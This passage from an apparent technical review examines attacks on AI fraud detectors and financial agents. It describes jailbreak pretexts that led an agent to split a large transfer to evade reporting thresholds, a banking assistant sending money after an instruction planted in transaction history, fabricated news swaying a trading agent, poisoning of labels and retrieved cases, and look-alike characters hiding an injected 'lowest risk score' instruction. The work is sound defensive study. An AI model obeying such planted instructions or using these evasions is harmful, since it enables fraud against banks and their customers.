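The last column matters more when an adversary can try several approaches. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted more than 93% of the attacks, yet for about a quarter of its vulnerabilities, at least one attack worked. Yang and colleagues observed that the two Claude models tended to ask for clarification when a request was ambiguous, while other models went ahead. Newer models may do better, but the benchmark hasn't covered those released in the second half of 2026.

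On average across the ten models, giving the agent a fictional role worked most often, at 33% of the time. Forged system instructions and requests framed as hypothetical each worked 31% of the time, emotional appeals 28%, and impersonating someone in authority 25%. The other three methods, which were commands formatted as data, requests that escalated over several turns, and encoded text, worked 21% to 23% of the time.

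In tests by Yang and colleagues, the two pretexts they class as financial, emotion and authority, scored only two to six points higher than two technical tricks, encoded text and commands formatted as data. They nevertheless conclude that pretexts adapted to finance are a significantly greater threat than technical tricks. The choice of model made a much bigger difference than the choice of pretext.

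In the money-laundering scenario, the agent acts as a compliance officer who reviews international transfers. It can check sanctions lists, compare trade documents, reject a transfer, send it or split it into smaller ones. In the published case, the attacker presents the request as a system test that will move no real money. The agent then splits a transfer of 1,000,000 into ten of 100,000, a classic way to avoid reporting thresholds. Yang and colleagues report a 100% success rate for this attack.

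The paper's "Compliance & AML" (anti-money laundering) results column may mislead readers looking for an overall money-laundering score, because it leaves out two relevant scenarios. The list of scenarios places the transfer review under securities and the analysis of suspicious transactions under credit, and the case counts show that the results follow this list.

FinVault's attackers also message the agent directly, as its users. An agent is supposed to act on its user's requests, so it has to decide which ones to refuse. By contrast, a fraud detector receives the adversary's text inside a record and should never follow instructions in that text. FinVault's attack success rates therefore don't transfer directly to fraud detectors, though its pretexts would be sensible to include in tests of injected text.

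A false statement can be a more effective attack than an injected instruction. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) attacked a trading agent through the news it reads about 15 US stocks. The agent was built mainly on GPT-4o-mini. Injected instructions changed its decision 14% of the time, and fabricated news changed it 62% of the time. Any change in the action or the number of shares counted as a success, even if it didn't help the attacker.

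The agent seemed to respond more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself. Some false reports changed every decision, but changed none when Wang and Saxena removed a named source or urgent wording and kept the claim the same. Using a larger model helped little. False factual reports still succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4o, and GPT-5 did no better.

The equivalent in fraud detection would be an invoice that cites a nonexistent purchase order. A model could ignore every injected command and still accept the order number as evidence, because detecting fraud requires it to use the invoice's contents. Separating instructions from data therefore wouldn't stop this attack. The detector would need to look up the purchase order in the company's own records.

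### What carries over to fraud detection

Searches of the research literature up to December 2026 found no study that planted instructions in transaction records and counted how many frauds a language model then missed. Gabani found that most of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation had no adversarial testing of any kind. Banks may have run such tests privately. The omission is surprising because the risk is well known. For example, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) warns of prompt injection through untrusted documents in the review of money-laundering alerts.

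The closest test is in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which includes a run of a banking assistant from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that use tools. A user asks the assistant, running on Llama-3.1-8B, how much they spent on a New Year's gift. The bank's tool returns the transaction history, which contains a planted instruction to send money to an unknown account. The assistant sends 10.99 to that account, then answers the question correctly and mentions that it has sent a transaction. This is a single run on a small, old model, but it shows that a model can treat text in a transaction history as a command.

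The sentiment studies are much weaker evidence about fraud. They show that some models read financial text unreliably, but they don't show that those models miss fraud. How much this matters depends on how much of the detector's score comes from text.

In the invented AnoLLM example, "roof repair" contributed 2.6 points to the transfer's score of 18.7. Replacing it with a reference that the model fully expected would remove those points, but the score would still be 16.1, far above the 5 of an ordinary payment, so the thief could not get the transfer through by rewording alone. In scam messages and company filings, the wording is most of the evidence, so changing it could do more damage. For filings, however, an attack may make little difference, because the models tested in *AuditFraudBench* missed most misleading passages even without one.

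Prompt injection has no such limit. When a detector asks a model for a score from 1 to 5, the model bases its answer on the whole prompt at once, so the payment reference has no fixed weight. If the model follows an instruction in the reference to answer 1, the bank releases the transfer, even though the amount, the time and the new payee all look suspicious.

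## Attacks on past cases, labels and retraining

The edits described so far change one payment at a time, whereas poisoning can affect every later decision that depends on the corrupted cases. The attacker has to wait, however, until the bank retrains its model or adds new cases to its store. The damage can come from wrong labels, planted records that make a fraud look normal, or corrupted cases that end up in the prompt.

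### Frauds recorded as legitimate

Fraudsters can corrupt a bank's labels without breaking into its database, because the bank may treat a payment as legitimate if the detector passed it and no customer complained. The hypothetical bank's detector misses 200 of 1,000 frauds. If customers report half of those, the other 100 enter the training data as legitimate payments. Only one label in 10,000 is then wrong, but a tenth of the frauds now serve as examples of safe payments.

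In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues built an attack on this weakness. They added synthetic frauds to two datasets of real bank payments and attacked established fraud detectors, not language models. Their simulated attacker tests frauds on a surrogate model and submits those it doesn't flag. If the bank's detector also misses them, they join the next training set as legitimate payments, and the attacker can move on to larger amounts.

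With full knowledge of the detector, the attacker stole up to €1 million from 30 victims undetected. With partial or no knowledge, the bank detected the attacks 55% to 91% of the time, but some lasted a couple of months, and the average amount stolen ranged from €41,995 to €388,342. These totals include money the attacker would have stolen by evasion alone, so they don't show how much the poisoning added.

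Common defences work badly here. Many search the training data for outliers, but these frauds imitate the victim's usual payments. Paladini and colleagues tried one such defence and found no significant improvement. Other defences look for labels that an attacker has changed, but here the bank itself assigned the wrong label.

Other experiments flip the labels directly. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) flipped 5% of the labels in a dataset of one million insurance claims. A random forest's recall fell from 88% to 47%, and its precision from 79% to 38%.

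Those figures are inconsistent with each other. The published accuracy after the attack, 74.5%, fits the recall and false-positive rate only if about 45% of claims were fraudulent, but the precision implies about 3.5%. The described workflow also flips the labels before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test labels may be wrong too. If 2% of claims were fraudulent and 5% of all labels were flipped, 72% of the claims labelled as fraud would be honest, and a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of only 28%. Some of the reported damage may therefore come from wrong test labels rather than a worse model.

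Zeng and colleagues describe a targeted label-flipping attack by Gallagher and colleagues (2022) on models that predict financial prices. The attack ranked training samples by how profitable they were in a simulation, then swapped the "buy" and "sell" labels on the worst 10%. Trading losses rose by more than 130%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that random flips, which need less computation, can do comparable damage. The two studies don't support that comparison, because one measures missed insurance fraud and the other trading losses.

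### Records that shift what counts as normal

A detector that learns only from normal records, such as AnoLLM, has no fraud labels to corrupt. An adversary can still add records that make a planned fraud look common. In the earlier example, the €4,800 transfer scored 18.7 and an ordinary payment scored 5. Because the score is logarithmic, each tenfold rise in the frequency of similar records lowers the transfer's score by about 2.3.

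The table shows what would happen if the model's probabilities exactly matched the frequencies in a training set of 1,000,000 payments.

| Planted copies of the transfer | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.7 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 |

The first ten copies lower the score more than the next 990. If the bank's threshold were 12, ten copies would get the transfer released. The amounts wouldn't have to match exactly, because rounding gives nearby amounts the same text. A real model won't match frequencies this closely, especially for rare records, so the table is only a rough guide.

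Repeated retraining allows an adversary to corrupt a model gradually. Zeng and colleagues report an experiment by Zhan and colleagues (2024), who added a few malicious points to a synthetic two-dimensional dataset before each update. The model misclassified 0.21% of cases after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. A reviewer who checked after round ten would have found few errors. However, the final jump is surprisingly steep, and two-dimensional data is much simpler than payment data.

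Physical monitoring systems have the same weakness. Kure and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ino and colleagues directed sound at the motion sensors of an anomaly detector for factory machines while it was learning. The detector later classified abnormal vibrations as normal.

### Corrupted cases in the prompt

FinFRE-RAG puts 20 similar labelled payments into the prompt, so a corrupted one can affect a decision without any retraining. Suppose that 14 of the 20 payments retrieved for the €4,800 transfer are frauds and six are legitimate. Suppose also that an adversary with several accounts at the bank has already sent similar transfers from them to other accounts they own. Nobody complained, so the bank labelled those transfers "not fraud".

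When a planted payment is more similar to the new transfer than an existing neighbour is, it replaces one neighbour in the prompt. The effect depends on which neighbours the planted payments replace.

| Planted cases among the 20 | Frauds left if frauds and honest payments drop out in proportion | Frauds left if only frauds drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 (70%) | 14 (70%) |
| 2 | 12.6 on average (63%) | 12 (60%) |
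| 5 | 10.5 on average (53%) | 9 (45%) |
| 10 | 7 (35%) | 4 (20%) |

A model that followed the majority would release the transfer if ten cases were planted, and perhaps if five were. Gemma 3 relies on the share of frauds, but Tan and colleagues' results don't show how low that share must fall before the model changes its answer.

Ten planted payments are only 0.001% of a store of one million, so they would barely change the overall fraud rate. They can still have a large effect because fraud is rare. To enter the prompt, a planted case must be closer to the new payment than that payment's twentieth-nearest neighbour. An ordinary lunchtime payment has thousands of near-identical neighbours, so a planted case would rarely be among the nearest twenty. If the store holds only a few dozen examples of a type of fraud, the twentieth neighbour may be quite different from the new payment, and a close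 imitation would easily replace it.

The labelling process also helps the adversary, because a payment is labelled "not fraud" by default if nobody complains, while a "fraud" label usually requires a report or an investigation.

### How far one altered example can move an answer

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024), Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues tested how much control an adversary gains by altering examples in a prompt. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, only on linear regression. Each prompt contained 40 examples, each with 20 numbers and a result, and the model had to predict the result for a new set of numbers.

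For the simplest model, which has a single layer, they proved that one altered example can force any answer at all. Apart from some learned weights, this model's prediction for a new record x is

(1/N) × Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

where yᵢ is the label of example i, and xᵢ · x measures how strongly its numbers line up with those of the new record. Suppose that this similarity is 1 for all 20 neighbours, and that frauds have the label +1 and honest payments −1. With 14 frauds and six honest payments, the prediction is 0.4. If an adversary could change one fraud's label to −27, the prediction would fall to −1, the same as if all 20 cases were honest.

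A bank's yes-or-no labels can't be set to −27, and changing one from fraud to honest lowers the prediction only to 0.3. The proof also covers changes to an example's numbers instead of its label, but again with no limit on their size. It therefore provides little information about a store that accepts only real payments with yes-or-no labels.

Larger transformers, with eight layers and the GPT-2 design, were harder to control through labels, and the attack generally had to alter several of them. But changing the numbers in a single example still brought the prediction very close to the attacker's target, and adding layers gave no consistent protection.

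Longer prompts helped against a fixed number of corrupted examples but not against a fixed share. A bank that retrieved 40 cases instead of 20 might dilute the effect of two planted payments, but an adversary who could plant four would restore the original share.

These attacks used full access to the model, and they often failed on another large model that differed only in its random starting values. The models had also never processed text, so language models may have this weakness, but the results don't measure it.

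### Retrieval under attack

Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, tested the language model LLaMA-2-7B on six text classification datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews and deciding whether one passage supports another, but none involved fraud detection. They compared randomly chosen examples with examples retrieved by three search methods. The table gives the percentage by which each attack reduced the model's accuracy, averaged over the datasets.

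| What the attack changes | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the query, average of three attacks | 59% | 54–55% |
| Wording of the examples | 24% | 28–31% |
| Labels of the examples, without limits | 89% | 89–91% |
| Labels of the examples, keeping the total for each label | 60% | 53–56% |
| Half the examples, replaced with unrelated text | 4% | 5–6% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps against edits to the query but makes the model more vulnerable to edits of the examples. Retrieval helped against query edits with all three search methods. It clearly made the model more vulnerable to changes in the examples' wording, but not to changes in their labels, since retrieval did better on average when the attacker had to keep the label totals the same. Wrong labels did severe damage with or without retrieval, while unrelated text did very little.

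The label attack is also stronger than any attack the adversary at the example bank could carry out. For each query, it measures which labels affect the model most and swaps those first. Someone who plants payments weeks ahead can't choose labels that way.

LLaMA-2-7B is now obsolete. Label attacks designed on one model were less effective against models tuned to follow instructions, the kind a bank would probably use. But newer models can still depend heavily on retrieved labels, as all six did in Tan and colleagues' PAYSIM test. Models built for tables may have the same weakness, but *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* assumes their labelled examples are uncorrupted.

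Yu and colleagues propose DARD, a training-free defense against edited queries. They altered stored examples with typos and substituted words, then added the versions that fooled the model to the store with their correct labels. Each prompt may include only one version of any example, because without that limit, variants of the same example filled most of the prompt and made the results worse.

DARD was tested on one dataset, where the model decides whether a passage supports a statement. The best version reduced the average loss of accuracy under attack to 59%, from 74% without the defence. These figures come from different search methods, so the comparison is not quite fair. When the search method stayed the same, DARD reduced the loss from 88% to 59% for one method and by about 11 percentage points for each of the other two.

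Those gains may be smaller on new queries, because Yu and colleagues chose which examples to alter by searching for those closest to the test queries. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, with 7,293 distinct examples coming from a training set of 2,489. DARD's tests covered only edited queries, so they provide no evidence that it protects against planted cases or wrong labels.

### Protecting the case store

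The bank can start by recording, for each past case, who made the payment, who or what assigned the label, when, and on what grounds. "Not fraud" may mean that an investigator checked the payment or only that nobody complained, and the two shouldn't carry the same weight in the prompt.

Provenance also makes the damage easier to repair. If the bank discovers that an account belongs to a fraudster, it can delete every case from that account. In a retrieval system, the deleted cases stop affecting decisions at once, but a trained model has to be retrained. Kure and colleagues describe a method by Baracaldo and colleagues that uses the history of training data to filter out poisoned records. The method detected these records better than earlier defences, but complete histories aren't always available.

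Waiting to admit cases gives victims time to report fraud. If half of the 100 unreported frauds at the example bank came to light within 90 days, a 90-day wait would halve the number of wrong labels. It would not keep out transfers between an adversary's own accounts, because nobody will report them. The wait also slows the detector's response to new types of fraud. The bank could admit confirmed frauds immediately and delay only payments labelled honest, but frauds would then dominate the most recent cases, and honest customers who started doing something new might trigger more false alarms.

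A limit on cases per customer works better against planted transfers. Suppose each prompt may include only one case per customer, and the original 20 neighbours all come from different customers. Only one of ten planted payments from the same account could then enter the prompt, which would still contain at least 13 frauds. An adversary could evade this limit by using ten accounts, so it should apply to each group of accounts that share a device, an address or a payee. Planted payments from accounts that the bank fails to link would still enter the prompt.

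When auditing old labels, the bank should first check payments labelled honest whose nearest neighbours from other customers are mostly confirmed frauds. This would pick out the planted transfers, which have to resemble a fraud to be useful to the attacker. If 100 of a million payments had wrong labels, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

It would probably miss the frauds that Paladini and colleagues simulated, because those resemble the victim's honest payments. To find them, the bank needs new evidence from outside the store, such as a late complaint or the discovery that a payee's account has received stolen money. The bank can then recheck every earlier payment to that account and correct the labels before the next retraining.

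## Training the model to withstand manipulated records

After correcting its past cases, a bank can add made-up ones to the training data by disguising known frauds as a thief might and keeping their "fraud" labels. Training a model on manipulated examples with their correct labels is called *adversarial training*. It has made some detectors much harder to evade, but mainly with the kinds of disguise used in training. Nearly all the evidence comes from models built for tabular data, not language models.

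### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training sets a model's weights, θ, to minimise its average error on past records. Adversarial training minimises the average error when every record arrives in its worst feasible form:

minimise over θ: the average, over all records (x, y), of max L(θ, x′, y) for x′ in E(x).

Here y is the true label, L measures the model's error, and E(x) is the set of feasible edits used to define robust recall. For an honest payment, E(x) can contain only the payment itself, because honest customers have no reason to disguise their payments.

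The earlier detector that scores a transfer's amount (a) and hour (h) as 0.5a + 0.5h can illustrate one training step. The fraudulent €4,800 transfer at 2 a.m. has a = 5.0 and h = 3.0, so it scores 4.0, above the threshold of 3. Suppose the bank searches only for disguises that change the time.

1. The search finds the worst edit. Moving the transfer to 2 p.m., the bank's average hour, cuts h to 0 and the score to 2.5, so the detector would release it.
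2. The bank keeps the label "fraud", because the thief would still be stealing €4,800.
3. The bank updates the model. It converts the score to a probability of fraud, p = 1/(1 + e^(3 − score)), which is 0.38. For a fraud, the standard update raises each weight by the learning rate × (1 − p) × the field's value. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on the amount rises by 0.1 × 0.62 × 5.0 = 0.31, to 0.81. The weight on the hour stays at 0.5, because h is 0.

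The disguised transfer now scores 4.06, and the detector holds it. But the same update causes new false alarms. At 2 p.m., the old detector held only transfers of €5,700 or more, while the new one holds anything above about €3,630, including a customer's legitimate €4,800 payment to a builder. Real training also includes legitimate payments, which lower the weight again.

The thief could respond to the update by sending €3,600 at 2 p.m., so the bank has to search for manipulated records again. Fursov and colleagues describe a simpler version of this training that generates the manipulated examples once and fine-tunes on them, and other versions that generate new examples at every training iteration. The simpler version takes less computation, but it trains the model on examples made to fool an earlier version of it.

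### Results on payments and loans

Melo and colleagues tested the full procedure on about 34 million real online card payments, using LightGBM, a tree method. In each round they disguised 5% of the training frauds, updated the model, and attacked every fraud in a separate validation set to check progress. Each edit changed the raw payment, and auxiliary models estimated the effect on computed fields such as weekly totals, because recalculating card histories inside the training loop was too slow. Even so, attacks that could change a payment's time took four times as long to run.

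The results use the AUC restricted to false-positive rates up to 1%, where fraud detectors usually operate. Adversarial training prevented a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the most aggressive attacks, the original model did no better than guessing, while the adversarially trained models still did better. On unaltered payments, they scored 4% to 7% lower than the original.

Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how many frauds are disguised. The hypothetical bank's detector catches 80% of undisguised frauds but only 30% if every thief uses the best available disguise. Suppose adversarial training changes these figures to 76% and 60% with no extra false alarms. The bank would then catch more fraud overall only if more than about 12% of frauds were disguised this way.

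Searching for more extreme edits did not always help. Melo and colleagues trained one model only on edits that scored up to 30 on their difficulty scale, a limit that ruled out switching to another stolen card. This model withstood small edits better than models trained on larger edits did. A bank should therefore set the limits of the search according to its threat model, not make them as wide as its computing budget allows.

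In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues tried adversarial training on a small neural network. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). A random ranking would have a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of fraud or default in the data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
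| IEEE-CIS payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 |
| European card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 |

Adversarial training clearly improved the results on loans. About 20% of the loans defaulted, so the attack had made the ranking worse than random, and the training removed the damage. The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov are not much larger than the variation between the three training runs. On the European payments, the runs varied too much for a useful comparison. The training and the test used the same attack method with the same ε, so a different attack might do more damage.

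Pandey and colleagues (2023) shortened the search by training a network to choose which few fields to change. According to a survey of attacks on financial AI by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, the network tended to choose fields of middling importance, which affect the score but attract less scrutiny than the most important ones. Limiting existing attacks to those fields cut the number of queries by about 75%. Adversarial training on the resulting examples, from IEEE-CIS and the European card payments, reduced attack success rates by roughly 40%. The survey does not report the starting rate or whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. If 80% of attacks had succeeded before, the new rate would be about 48% in the first case and 40% in the second.

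### Training on small changes when fraudsters make large ones

Many forms of adversarial training borrow their limits from image research and consider only small changes to each standardised field. In *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on transactions from a large online payment company. They trained models on data from October and November 2022 and tested them on data from December 2022 and January 2023. The test period included a real wave of attacks, starting on 1 January, by fraudsters who had found flaws in the company's detector. The attacks doubled the company's monthly loss rate.

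Adversarial training often worsened performance. An ordinary neural network had an AUC of 0.751 over the test period. Three of the four kinds of adversarial training lowered it to between 0.554 and 0.650, and the fourth raised it only to 0.756.

On the public IEEE-CIS data, one of these methods cut F1 on unaltered payments from 0.83 to 0.60 but raised F1 under a strong attack from 0.03 to 0.47. Tan, Zhao and colleagues also simulated a fraudster who pays to falsify each field. When the fraudster had a budget of 20 units, the ordinary model had a higher F1 than the adversarially trained model (0.74 against 0.59). With 100 units, the adversarially trained model had the higher F1 (0.57 against 0.42).

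These losses on ordinary data are much larger than the 4% to 7% that Melo and colleagues found. The studies used different models and datasets, and they also considered different edits. Melo and colleagues searched over changes that a card thief could make, such as using another card, while the image-style methods prepared the model for tiny shifts in every field at once.

Tan, Zhao and colleagues propose an alternative called GAMER, which trains a model with some fields randomly left out. A fraudster gains nothing by falsifying a field that the detector ignores. Experts at the company set the gain from a successful evasion at 100 and the cost of falsifying a field at 81, 72.25 or 42.25, depending on how hard the field is to falsify. GAMER used those fields with probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65, the square roots of cost divided by gain. The system also runs an ordinary model on all the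 fields. If a statistical test shows that the two models disagree strongly, the system treats the record as falsified and relies on the model trained with missing fields.

On the company's data, GAMER raised the neural network's AUC from 0.751 to 0.790 and its F1 from 0.550 to 0.683. The paper's headline figure is a 67.5% average improvement in F1, which comes from a day-by-day comparison using a tree model. Over the whole test period, the tree model's F1 improved by about 25%. The labels came from customer complaints, so unreported frauds counted as honest.

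### Guarantees within a fixed distance

A bank may train its detector on many kinds of manipulation and still miss one that works. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical guarantee that no change to a record within a stated distance can alter the decision. Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain this guarantee. The bank makes many copies of a record, adds random noise to the standardised fields, runs the detector on each copy and takes the majority decision.

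Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every field, and the detector flags a share p of the noisy copies, where p is above one half. The majority decision then stays the same for every record within the distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The guarantee holds because two nearby records produce largely overlapping clouds of noisy copies, so the share flagged can change only gradually from one to the other. The bank can't observe p exactly, so it uses a cautious lower estimate from a large sample.

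With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 1.16. At the example bank, one standard deviation is €900 or four hours. The guarantee would cover the thief cutting the €4,800 transfer by €1,000, a distance of 1.11. It wouldn't cover moving the transfer from 2 a.m. to noon, a distance of 2.5, although that costs the thief only about €100. To cover the move at the same p, the bank would need a σ of about 1.07, which means noise with a standard deviation of roughly €970 in the amount and more than four hours in the time. That much noise would hide many of the differences between fraudulent and honest payments, so p would probably fall and reduce R again.

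Because the guarantee covers every record within a fixed distance, it also covers records that no thief could submit. Versions of smoothing for text randomly change or delete words, and they guarantee that the decision will stay the same if a thief changes no more than a limited number of words. But a thief can replace every word of a two-word payment reference.

A certified decision can also be wrong. If the model passes most noisy copies of a fraudulent record, the guarantee applies to that mistake.

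### Putting attacked cases in the context

Some models for tables can gain robustness without any change to their weights. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues tested TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which are transformers like language models but trained on synthetic tables instead of text. A user supplies up to 10,000 labelled rows as context, and the model uses them to predict the labels of new rows.

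The financial test used the Lending Club loans. The attacker had full access to the model and its context but had to obey the dataset's rules. The weaker attack followed the model's gradients and repaired the record at every step so that it obeyed those rules. The stronger attack ran the gradient attack first and then an evolutionary search, which keeps and recombines the most promising edits.

The "robust accuracy" that Djilani and colleagues report is recall under attack. They attack only the loans that went bad and measure the share that the model still identifies. False alarms don't affect the score, so a model that labelled every loan bad would score 100%. One of their models, TabNet, labelled every loan bad on another credit dataset.

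| Model and training | Recall without attack | Gradient attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, original | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| TabPFNv2, weights retrained | 62.7% | 20.6% | 12.0% |
| TabPFNv2, context replaced | 60.4% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| TabICL, original | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| TabICL, weights retrained | 54.4% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| TabICL, context replaced | 60.3% | 51.2% | 39.6% |
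| STG, ordinary training | 66.0% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| STG, adversarial training | 16.7% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| TabTransformer, ordinary training | 70.2% | 36.9% | 5.6% |
| TabTransformer, adversarial training | 74.5% | 70.5% | 69.9% |

STG and TabTransformer are neural networks trained specifically on the loan data. The paper's introduction gives 81.5% for the adversarially trained STG, but its results table gives 13.4%. TabTransformer has the best result in the table, at 69.9%.

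Replacing the context, which Djilani and colleagues call adversarial in-context learning, worked much better than retraining the weights. The method divides the context rows into five parts and attacks one part while the other four serve as context. The attacked rows keep their true labels and replace the originals, so the context for the next part already includes some attacked rows. After attacking all five parts, the method shuffles the rows into new parts and starts again, for up to 20 rounds. Every attack starts from the original version of a row, so the changes cannot build up beyond the limit.

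This process uses the same min-max objective as before, except that the bank adjusts the context instead of θ. Djilani and colleagues prove that the process converges under five assumptions. One of these is that each replacement lowers the expected error under attack, so they assume most of what a user would want to know. Convergence also does not guarantee high recall.

The defence had little effect on false alarms. Without an attack, TabPFNv2's precision on loans fell from 33.9% to 33.4%. But hardening with the gradient attack alone took about two hours for TabPFNv2 and an hour and a quarter for TabICL, while setting up either model normally takes seconds.

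Hardening with only the gradient attack also made the model look more robust than it was. On a dataset of phishing web addresses, TabPFNv2 hardened in this way kept 94.7% recall against the same gradient attack but only 25.9% against the stronger attack, almost the same as the 25.2% with no defence. Anwar and colleagues found that training on a weak attack sometimes protected small transformers against stronger ones, but a bank can't assume this without testing attacks designed against the new defence.

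Adversarial training helped some of the specialised models and harmed others. On loans, TabTransformer improved greatly, and another network, RLN, raised its recall under attack from zero to 63.0%. STG lost most of its recall even without an attack, and TabNet stopped identifying any bad loans. Djilani and colleagues do not report the specialised models' precision after adversarial training, so the models that improved may also have raised more false alarms.

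Keeping the context secret protected TabPFNv2 better against some attacks than others. An attacker who designed edits using a tenth of the context reduced recall only to 46.0%. But edits designed on VIME, a specialised network trained on the same loan data, reduced recall to 9.9%, nearly as low as it fell under an attack with full access.

A method like DARD's might help a language model that uses retrieved cases, such as FinFRE-RAG. A well-disguised fraud resembles honest payments, so the search may return mostly honest neighbours. If the bank stored correctly labelled, disguised copies of known frauds, some of them would probably appear in the prompt. DARD's tests did not cover fraud detection, and the method may work differently with 20 cases in a prompt than with thousands in a context. The bank would also need to mark the copies as artificial to keep them from distorting its fraud statistics.

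### Training language models on evasive text

*FinRegGuard* (2026) trained language models to recognise attempts to get around financial rules. Its 100,000 samples draw on 75 US regulatory documents, and each sample includes an evasive request, an analysis of it and a compliant response. The tests covered seven methods and five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The methods combined prompting, two kinds of training and an optional format for structured regulatory reasoning.

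The best model that was prompted without training reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.443. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the desired answers, raised Gemma3-4B from 0.126 to 0.581. But fine-tuned models averaged only 0.434, about the same as the best prompted model. Structured reasoning produced citations that people could check, but it performed worse than plain fine-tuning.

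Preference training (DPO), which trains the model to favour the better of two responses, did much worse, with an average of 0.112. A model trained this way may learn to write answers that sound compliant without learning to tell evasive requests from legitimate ones, though the published averages can't confirm this.

FinRegGuard's results concern requests to a compliance assistant, not payments or ledger entries. The training also uses a fixed set of evasive requests, whereas full adversarial training searches for new ones that fool the updated model.

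*FinGuard* (2026) comes somewhat closer to adversarial training of a detector. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect breaches of Chinese financial regulations in conversations with language models, using training data that included eight kinds of adversarial rewrite. The model outperformed much larger general-purpose models on the project's own benchmark, but its robustness to other kinds of attack is unknown. The scam detector in *Scam Shield* was also trained on messages that had already been altered.

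None of these studies applies the full min-max procedure to a language model that scores payments, ledger entries or account networks. The procedure would need a different design for a detector such as AnoLLM, because there are no labelled frauds to disguise.

Labels are also harder to keep correct when the altered records contain free text. Changing the time of a stolen transfer to 2 p.m. doesn't make it legitimate, but rewriting a scam message can remove the demand that made it a scam. If the rewrite is still labeled "fraud", the model learns to flag harmless messages. A person would need to check at least a sample of the rewrites.

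The search would also be slow. At Gemma 3-12B's speed of about 1.4 seconds per payment, trying 200 disguises for each of 1,000 frauds one at a time would take more than three days, and the bank would have to repeat the search as the model changed. A smaller surrogate model could find candidate disguises faster, but the bank would still need to test the most promising ones on the real detector.

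## Checks and limits around the model

A bank can also put checks around the model, so that some manipulated records never reach it and one wrong answer from the model isn't enough to release the money. Suppose the thief sends the €4,800 transfer at noon instead of 2 a.m., replaces the two o's in "roof" with identical-looking Cyrillic letters, and adds an instruction to the reference for any automated reader to give the lowest risk score. The bank's payment system accepts any character.

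### Repairing the characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives the Latin and Cyrillic o different numbers. *Data interference* (2025) describes Unicode's normalisation procedures, which merge equivalent ways of encoding a character. They leave look-alikes such as these unchanged because Unicode treats them as separate letters. The detector of AI-generated text in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) therefore first applies a table of known look-alikes. It then simplifies quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces.

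The detector in that study applies these steps only to the text it is judging. Also cleaning the training text removed the altered examples that the detector could have learned from. A bank should also keep the original text, because stripping accents can make two different names identical.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) recommends targeting the specific patterns that hide text rather than deleting every invisible character, since emoji also use some of these characters. It found that invisible text became much more dangerous when a model had tools that could decode it. With tools, a Claude Sonnet model followed hidden instructions in 47.4% of tests and GPT-4o-mini in 0.9%, although some tests included a hint that hidden text was there. A model that only scores payments doesn't need such tools, so the bank can leave them out.

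*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original text with the cleaned version and raising an alert when they differ. In the example, cleaning restores "roof" by replacing two Cyrillic letters, and their presence in a Latin word is itself suspicious. Cleaning doesn't remove the instruction because it uses ordinary letters. Encoded instructions can also survive cleaning. The input scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), built for AI agents that make payments, caught look-alike and invisible characters. It missed instructions in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits, and only partly caught text split across several fields.

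Some detectors fail completely on unfamiliar characters. In *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues (2025) put look-alike letters into 5 of 1,016 mobile network messages. They had trained ten versions of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal records. Most had F1 scores above 0.75 before the alterations, but all ten crashed at the first altered message. Llama-3.1-8B processed every message, but its F1 was only 0.087 to 0.319, depending on how many earlier messages the prompt included.

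The autoencoders crashed because their code could not convert the new characters into numbers. Dayaratne and colleagues concede that error handling could prevent the crash, though the detector might then skip the message. Only two of the altered messages were attacks, and the published scores don't show whether Llama caught them. The study is therefore better evidence of a software fault than of an advantage of language models. A bank can guard against the same fault by holding any payment that a check cannot process and continuing to screen the rest.

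### Checking values, totals and column order

The next check rejects records that could not be real. A payment's country must match its account number, and the balance after the payment must equal the balance before it minus the amount. In a ledger entry, debits must equal credits. On a loan application, the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts.

The altered transfer passes all these checks because noon is a valid time and €4,800 is a valid amount. Thousands of altered loans in *FraudBench* also satisfied every rule.

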